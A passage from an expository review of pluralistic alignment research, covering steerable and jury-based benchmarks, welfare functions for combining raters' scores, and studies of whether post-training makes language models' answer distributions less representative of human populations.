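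When the prompt described the target, Llama 3.3 70B was 55% accurate on the moral questions and 57% accurate on the other set. Adams and colleagues raised these figures to 59% and 68% by having the model score each response on each attribute, then using a distance calculation to choose among the responses. Some of their targets are artificial, though, since hardly anyone wants an incorrect and incoherent answer.

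Other tests measure some of the same things. *Exploring Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses the term "trade-off steerability benchmarks" for datasets in which a model adopts one value or one group's majority view at a time. These datasets fit the roadmap's definition only as an extreme case, in which a function puts all its weight on one objective. *VALUEFLOW* is closer to a sliding scale because it evaluates how strongly a response expresses a value.

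Any weighted sum also sets an exchange rate between values. Under f1, a gain of 0.1 in security makes up for a loss of 0.4 in freedom. Philosophers who hold that values are incommensurable deny that such a rate exists, and Sorensen and colleagues concede that trade-off steerable benchmarks, like most of machine learning, are incompatible with this view. A multi-objective benchmark without a trade-off function avoids the problem, because checking for a Pareto improvement only requires comparing freedom with freedom and security with security, but it often can't rank two models. One can also read f1 more modestly, as a description of what one user will accept. That reading is enough for customization and doesn't require a view about what freedom is really worth.

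### Jury-pluralistic benchmarks

In a jury-pluralistic benchmark, the objectives are people's ratings. Each juror j_i gives a response a score, and a welfare function combines the scores into one. Sorensen and colleagues give a family of such functions for n jurors:

w_α = ((1/n) × Σ j_i^(1−α))^(1/(1−α)), for α ≥ 0 and α ≠ 1

At α = 1 the function is the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of the scores. A higher α gives the lowest scores more weight. Suppose three jurors rate answer A at 9, 9 and 1, and all three rate answer B at 5.

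| α | Answer A | Answer B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary average) | 6.33 | 5 | A |
| 1 (geometric mean) | 4.33 | 5 | B |
| Infinity (lowest score only) | 1 | 5 | B |

The winner changes at α ≈ 0.71. The ratings don't determine which α is right, so whoever sets it decides how much the unhappy juror counts. At α = 0 the benchmark averages preferences, which is what critics of RLHF complain about, but the averaging is explicit and anyone can recompute the result with another α.

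The formula also assumes that a 5 from one juror means the same as a 5 from another. Suppose the third juror is just a harsh grader, whose 1 and 5 correspond to the others' 5 and 9. After correcting for this, A scores 9, 9 and 5, and B scores 5, 5 and 9. The geometric mean now favors A, by 7.40 to 6.08, and the lowest scores are tied. A high α can therefore protect a strict grader instead of a dissatisfied minority. Using rankings instead of scores removes this problem but ignores how strongly people feel. For example, A wins a majority vote two to one no matter how much the third juror hates it.

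### Ratings for a jury

A jury benchmark needs ratings linked to the people who gave them. The best-known source is *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024). Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models, often about values or controversial subjects. Participants rated the responses on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a score from 1 to 100. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that such scores are harder to compare between people than rankings are.

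Kirk and colleagues used the data to run something close to a jury benchmark of whole models. They let a sample of participants choose a model by average rating and then measured how well it suited everyone else. Small samples tended to choose worse models. In the United States, a sample of 100 white participants seemed to choose better for the population as a whole than a representative sample of the same size, but its choices left non-white participants worse off. No model satisfied a majority. Even the most popular one had only a 45% chance of being a participant's favorite when shown with three randomly chosen others.

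PRISM is less suited to judging individual responses, because the participants wrote their own prompts and rarely rated the same text. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes a method that could predict the missing ratings by learning a few shared reward functions and representing each potential juror as a weighted mix of them. The benchmark would then depend on the accuracy of the simulated jurors, and Sorensen and colleagues recommend checking them against human jurors.

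Community Alignment, a dataset from Meta, has more overlap between raters, with at least ten people judging each of 2,582 sets of responses. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes the dataset, which contains 233,319 comparisons collected in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Raters chose between responses instead of scoring them, so the data suit voting rules better than the welfare formula above.

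Zhang and colleagues also found that a model's responses often vary too little in their values for raters to express what they prefer, and a larger jury can't fix this. For example, if someone writes to a chatbot about a loss, some people prefer a reply that draws on their faith and others prefer a secular one, but raters can express this preference only if they see both. On everyday prompts, sets of four responses from the same model included one with traditional values only 15% of the time on average. Asking the model for four responses that represent diverse values raised this to 60%. Standard training methods learned a preference for traditional values poorly from PRISM's original responses, which came from 21 different models, and much better from responses that a single model had written to be diverse.

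## Distributional pluralism and whether post-training reduces it

A model's responses can vary too little for raters to express their preferences. Under distributional pluralism, the responses should vary as much as the answers of the people the model represents.

### The definition

Sorensen and colleagues start from a reference population G, the people whose answers a model should match. A model M is distributionally pluralistic with respect to G if, for any prompt x, it is as likely as G to give each response y, or P_M(y | x) = P_G(y | x). If G is Japanese adults and 60% of them favor a policy, 60% of the model's answers should favor it.

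Distributional pluralism suits researchers who use a model as a stand-in for a population, for instance to test a survey before paying respondents. It is less suited to advice, because someone who asks once gets one view at random. Sorensen and colleagues also doubt its value in customer support, where a company needs tight control over the answers.

The definition requires choosing a population G, and Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that the right one for a general system like ChatGPT is unclear. For many open-ended questions, nobody has data on how often people give each response. The model also has to express harmful views as often as the population does. If 60% of a population give one answer, 35% give another and 5% give a racist one, a model that matches them gives the racist answer 5% of the time. Sorensen and colleagues suggest allowing only reasonable answers, as in Overton pluralism.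 The model would then give the other two answers about 63% and 37% of the time, which matches only the people who gave those answers. This is a sensible compromise, but someone must again decide which answers are reasonable.

### Measuring the distance

To compare a model with a population, Sorensen and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon distance. For two distributions P and Q, let M now stand for their average, (P + Q)/2. Then:

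distance = √(½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M))

With base-2 logarithms, the distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answer in common. A model that puts nearly all its probability on the most common answer is far from the human distribution only when people disagree. If people split 60/40, a model at 50/50 is about 0.09 away and a model at 98/2 is about 0.43 away. But if people split 95/5, the model at 50/50 is 0.45 away and the one at 98/2 is only 0.07 away.

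Some studies report the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the square of the distance, and using natural logarithms instead of base 2 makes every distance about 17% smaller. Wu and Bodhwani ask researchers to state which version they use. They also warn that the distance can be small even when a model leaves out a minority's answer. If people split 70/20/10 across three answers and a model splits 70/30/0, the model misplaces only a tenth of its answers but never gives the one that one person in ten would give.

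### The argument from next-word prediction

Sorensen and colleagues hypothesize that current alignment techniques can reduce distributional pluralism with respect to internet users. They start from pretraining, which penalizes a model more when it gives less probability to the text that actually came next. Suppose 60% of writers continue a passage with answer A and 40% with answer B, and the model gives A probability q. Its average penalty is −0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q), which is lowest at q = 0.6, where it is 0.67, compared with 1.58 at q = 0.98. Pretraining therefore pushes a model to match the writers, whereas a model that only maximizes reward in RLHF always gives A.

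Sorensen and colleagues point out two gaps in the argument. A model that sees the same text repeatedly may memorize it, and other clues in a passage may reveal which answer is coming. The population is also odd, because each person counts once for every post they write.

Instruction tuning complicates the argument further, because it usually applies the same penalty as pretraining but to different text. If the training data contain one carefully written answer per request, a model that matches the data will give that kind of answer every time. The choice of examples could therefore reduce variety even without RLHF.

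### The 2024 experiment

Sorensen and colleagues tested base models from the Llama, Gemma and GPT-3 families against their post-trained versions. They used 741 questions from GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of international survey questions, and 120 items from a personality test, such as whether "make friends easily" describes the respondent accurately. For each question, they recorded the probability the model gave to each answer letter as its next word, and averaged the results over five prompts. They compared these distributions with survey answers from people in Japan, the United States and Germany, and with personality-test answers from a global sample.

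Gemma 7B's distance from Japanese opinion rose from 0.33 before post-training to 0.51 after it, and Llama 2 13B's rose from 0.40 to 0.55. The distance also grew in every other comparison except GPT-3 on the personality items, where it fell from 0.60 to 0.44. Sorensen and colleagues advise caution about GPT-3 because they could not confirm whether "davinci-002" was the base model or how OpenAI had trained the other version.

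Two of the "aligned" models, Alpaca and Tulu, had only instruction tuning. Both were built on the first Llama, whose distance from Japanese opinion was 0.40. The distance was 0.45 for Alpaca and 0.54 for Tulu, so it can grow considerably without RLHF.

The models are long out of date, but one control from the experiment is still instructive. Base models spread their answers more widely than post-trained ones, and Sorensen and colleagues wanted to know how much of the results this alone explained. They randomly reassigned each model's probabilities among the answer options. This keeps the entropy (the spread of the distribution) the same but removes any connection between the probabilities and what the answers mean. The table gives distances from Japanese opinion.

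| Model | Real answers | Scrambled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, base | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| Gemma 7B, post-trained | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| Llama 2 13B, base | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Llama 2 13B, post-trained | 0.55 | 0.68 |

Base Gemma with scrambled answers is still closer to Japanese opinion than post-trained Gemma with its real ones. The gap between base and post-trained Gemma is 0.18 with real answers and 0.16 with scrambled ones. For Llama 2, it is 0.15 and 0.17. Much of the gap therefore reflects how widely the models spread probability across answers, rather than their knowledge of opinion. Scrambling also worsened the post-trained models' match to opinion about as much as the base models', which suggests that post-training left most of that knowledge intact.

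This doesn't refute the hypothesis, since matching a population includes matching how widely its answers are spread. But base models don't match that spread either. The average entropy of Japanese answers was 0.96, compared with 1.40 for base Gemma and 0.81 for post-trained Gemma. Base Gemma's answers were therefore more spread out than the Japanese public's, and a model with widely spread answers does fairly well on this measure even if it has learned little about the population.

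### Whether base models' survey answers mean anything

*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) argues that such answers mean very little. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave 43 models 25 multiple-choice questions from the American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau runs every year. The models tended to choose whichever option was labeled A. To remove this bias, the researchers averaged each model's answers over many orderings of the options. The base models' answers were then spread almost evenly across the options on every question. They split nearly evenly on the question about sex, as Americans do, but also on whether they had given birth in the past year, to which most Americans answer "no".

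A model that chooses every answer equally often will seem to represent whichever group is most evenly divided. Shibani Santurkar and colleagues had reported that base models were closest to the opinions of moderates, people with lower incomes, and Protestants and Catholics. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that these groups' answers were the closest to uniform within their categories.

The post-trained models' answers varied more from question to question, but they were still closer to uniform than to the census. Even GPT-4 was closer to the census than to uniform on only six of the 25 questions. Among models with more than 70 billion parameters, however, instruction tuning tended to bring the answers closer to the census, the opposite of what we would expect from the roadmap's hypothesis.

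This is a serious objection to the 2024 experiment. Its five prompts varied the answers in the worked examples, which is a weaker safeguard than varying the order of the options. But base models' answers are probably not pure noise. Scrambling base Gemma's answers raised its distance from 0.33 to 0.45, and scrambling a uniform distribution would have changed nothing. Part of that increase could still come from the order of the options, if the ones people prefer tend to be early in the list.

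### Diversity within a single response

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, accept that post-training makes a model's responses more alike, but dispute that useful information is lost. They compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B on 434 short questions about controversial topics, such as whether the gender pay gap is a myth, with five responses from each model per question. GPT-4 labeled each response "yes", "no", "both" or "other". The base model usually answered yes or no, while the chat model mostly presented both sides, in responses about eleven times as long.

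Lake and colleagues then used 50 other open-ended questions to look for information that the base model gave and the chat model left out. GPT-4 rated how much of each base response the chat response covered, and how helpful the base response was. Base responses with a lot of information missing from the chat response were mostly rated unhelpful. Lake and colleagues conclude that the chat model combines in one longer response the variety that the base model spreads across many short ones, so distributional pluralism falls while Overton pluralism rises.

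For someone seeking advice, this is often an improvement. A base model that says yes to one user and no to the next gives each of them only one side. But giving both sides is a minimal standard for Overton pluralism, and the chatbots in OvertonBench left many viewpoints uncovered. A response that gives both sides also doesn't show whether the population is split 60/40 or 95/5, so it doesn't help a researcher simulate a survey. Lake and colleagues tested models of up to 7 billion parameters on two English datasets and warn that their method can't detect views that the base model lacks.

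In creative work, too, one response cannot contain every alternative. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) compared models with people on three open-ended tasks, including writing fan fiction. Every model covered less of the range of human responses than other people did, and larger models did not consistently do better. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choices more random, increased coverage but also produced more responses outside the human range.

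### Stating a distribution and producing it

Several 2026 studies repeated the comparison on newer models. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) avoided the bias toward the letter A by removing the answer options. They had models answer 59 economics survey questions in their own words, 100 times each, and used a language model to match the answers to the survey's options. Separately, they asked each model what percentage of people would choose each option.

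They measured error as total variation distance, the share of answers that would have to change for two distributions to match. The figures below are averages over the general public and six groups, such as Democrats and Protestants.

| Model | Answering as individuals | Stating percentages |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B, base | 0.274 | 0.223 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B, post-trained | 0.427 | 0.185 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | not tested | 0.142 |
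| Equal shares for all options | 0.271 | 0.271 |

The base model was much better at answering as individuals, while the post-trained model was better at stating the percentages. The same was true of a 14-billion-parameter pair and partly true of a 7-billion-parameter pair, whose two versions were about equally good at stating percentages. But the base model's result of 0.274 is no better than giving every option an equal share, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues would have predicted. Base models did better on a measure that gives credit for choosing an option near the right one on an ordered scale. They beat equal shares in 20 of 21 comparisons, so their answers contain some information about opinion, though not much.

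Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, isolated the problem with a task that requires no knowledge of opinion. They told GPT-4o to answer A with 70% probability and B with 30%. It answered A all 200 times, yet it gave the correct distribution when they asked it to describe it. On 100 opinion questions, assigning GPT-4o a hundred personas and combining their answers gave an error of 0.46, while asking for the percentages directly gave 0.22. Asking directly is therefore better for a researcher who wants only the percentages, but it doesn't work for someone who needs a varied set of simulated people to talk to.

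Jang and colleagues also tested when in training models become worse at matching a stated distribution. They used OLMo 2, whose developers released a copy of the model from each stage. Its average error was 0.236 for the base model, 0.321 after instruction tuning, 0.411 after direct preference optimization, and 0.442 after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Additional pretraining did not cause a similar increase in another model, Qwen2.5. The increase therefore seems to come from training a model to be an assistant rather than from any single method.

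The effect also depends on how much people disagree. *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark of how well models simulate human behavior, found that instruction tuning improved predictions where people largely agreed and worsened them where people disagreed. The effect went from positive to negative at an entropy of about 0.8. We would expect this pattern from the 95/5 and 60/40 examples.

Evidence on larger models is limited because companies don't release the base versions of their most advanced ones. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) makes the broadest comparison, using records of 208,021 participants in psychology experiments. It measures how much probability each model gave to the choices participants made. Post-trained models did worse in nearly every comparison, and the best model overall was Qwen2.5-72B. The effect of instruction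 tuning was small, but it grew from 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Since base models kept improving, the problem does not seem to be going away in newer models.

Binz and colleagues also tested whether the narrower spread of answers explains the whole effect. If post-training only made a model more certain of its top answer, that answer would be right as often as before. They found that accuracy fell, so increased certainty can't be the only cause. Their experiments cover memory, language and decision-making more than political opinion, where the scrambling control suggests that spread matters most.

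### Matches that conceal errors about groups

A model can match a population's overall distribution of answers while misrepresenting the groups within it. In Wu and Bodhwani's 80/20 example, the model swaps two groups' answers. Its Jensen–Shannon distance is zero from the whole population but 0.53 from each group, so it meets the definition of distributional pluralism if G is the population but not if G is either group.

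The example is hypothetical, but Grief-Albert and colleagues found that base models reduced the differences between groups to about 70% of their true size, while post-trained models roughly doubled them. A post-trained model simulating Democrats and Republicans would therefore make them seem much further apart than they are.

### Training for the distribution

*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) tested a related ability, steering a model with examples. A prompt might contain 20 of one person's answers to the World Values Survey, and the model has to predict the next. Across 76 such comparisons, instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 and raised it in seven. Two of the seven involved predicting which chatbot response a person would prefer, which is close to what post-training optimizes. On tests of general knowledge and skills, where examples only show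 what the task is, instruction tuning helped more often than it hurt. Tuned models can still learn from examples, but they have trouble using them to override their default predictions.

The drop in accuracy was often slight. On the World Values Survey task, Gemma 3 12B's accuracy fell from 42.1% to 40.4% after tuning. But its average penalty for giving low probability to the person's real answer rose from 1.50 to 4.10, because the tuned model was far more confident when it was wrong.

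Instruction tuning also worsened distribution matching in 20 of 21 comparisons across seven datasets and three model families. The paper's text reports this result for every task, but its figures show that tuned Llama 3.1 8B did better than its base model at predicting random draws from an urn.

Sorensen, Newman and colleagues then developed a form of post-training meant to preserve the distribution. They assembled more than 90 tasks from over 40 data sources, including surveys, personal preferences and random draws. Training works as follows:

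1. Each training text starts with a description of the task, followed by many answers from the same person or process in random order. The description is left out a fifth of the time.
2. The model predicts each answer in turn, and the pretraining penalty applies only to the answers.
3. The model goes through the data only once, so that it learns the distribution instead of memorizing the answers.

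When the model predicts the first answer, it has only the task description, so it does best by matching how answers to that task vary. By the tenth answer, it has nine examples and does better by adjusting to the person who gave them. The same training therefore encourages both distributional and steerable pluralism.

On tasks from outside the training data, the resulting models matched distributions better than their base models in 10 of 21 comparisons, equally well in 10 and worse in one. Their average divergence was 0.069, compared with 0.083 for the base models and 0.228 for the instruction-tuned ones. The new models also gave over 90% of their probability to valid answers, while the base models gave about half. The divergence figures don't reflect this advantage because they count only the probability given to valid answers.

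Starting from the instruction-tuned models instead of the base models produced the same average divergence of 0.069, so the harm from ordinary instruction tuning is reversible, at least on this measure. Binz and colleagues report something similar for Centaur, a model that predicted people's choices in new experiments better after training on human choices in other experiments. Since post-training can also make a model more representative, the roadmap's hypothesis is best read as a claim about current training data and goals.

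Sorensen, Newman and colleagues tested models of only 8 to 14 billion parameters, which they did not build for chat. The models often ignored precise instructions such as "in five words", and they generally did worse than ordinary instruction-tuned models on standard benchmarks. It may be possible to combine the two kinds of training, but Sorensen, Newman and colleagues also raise the possibility that giving the single best reply and matching a distribution conflict so much that developers will need a separate model for each.
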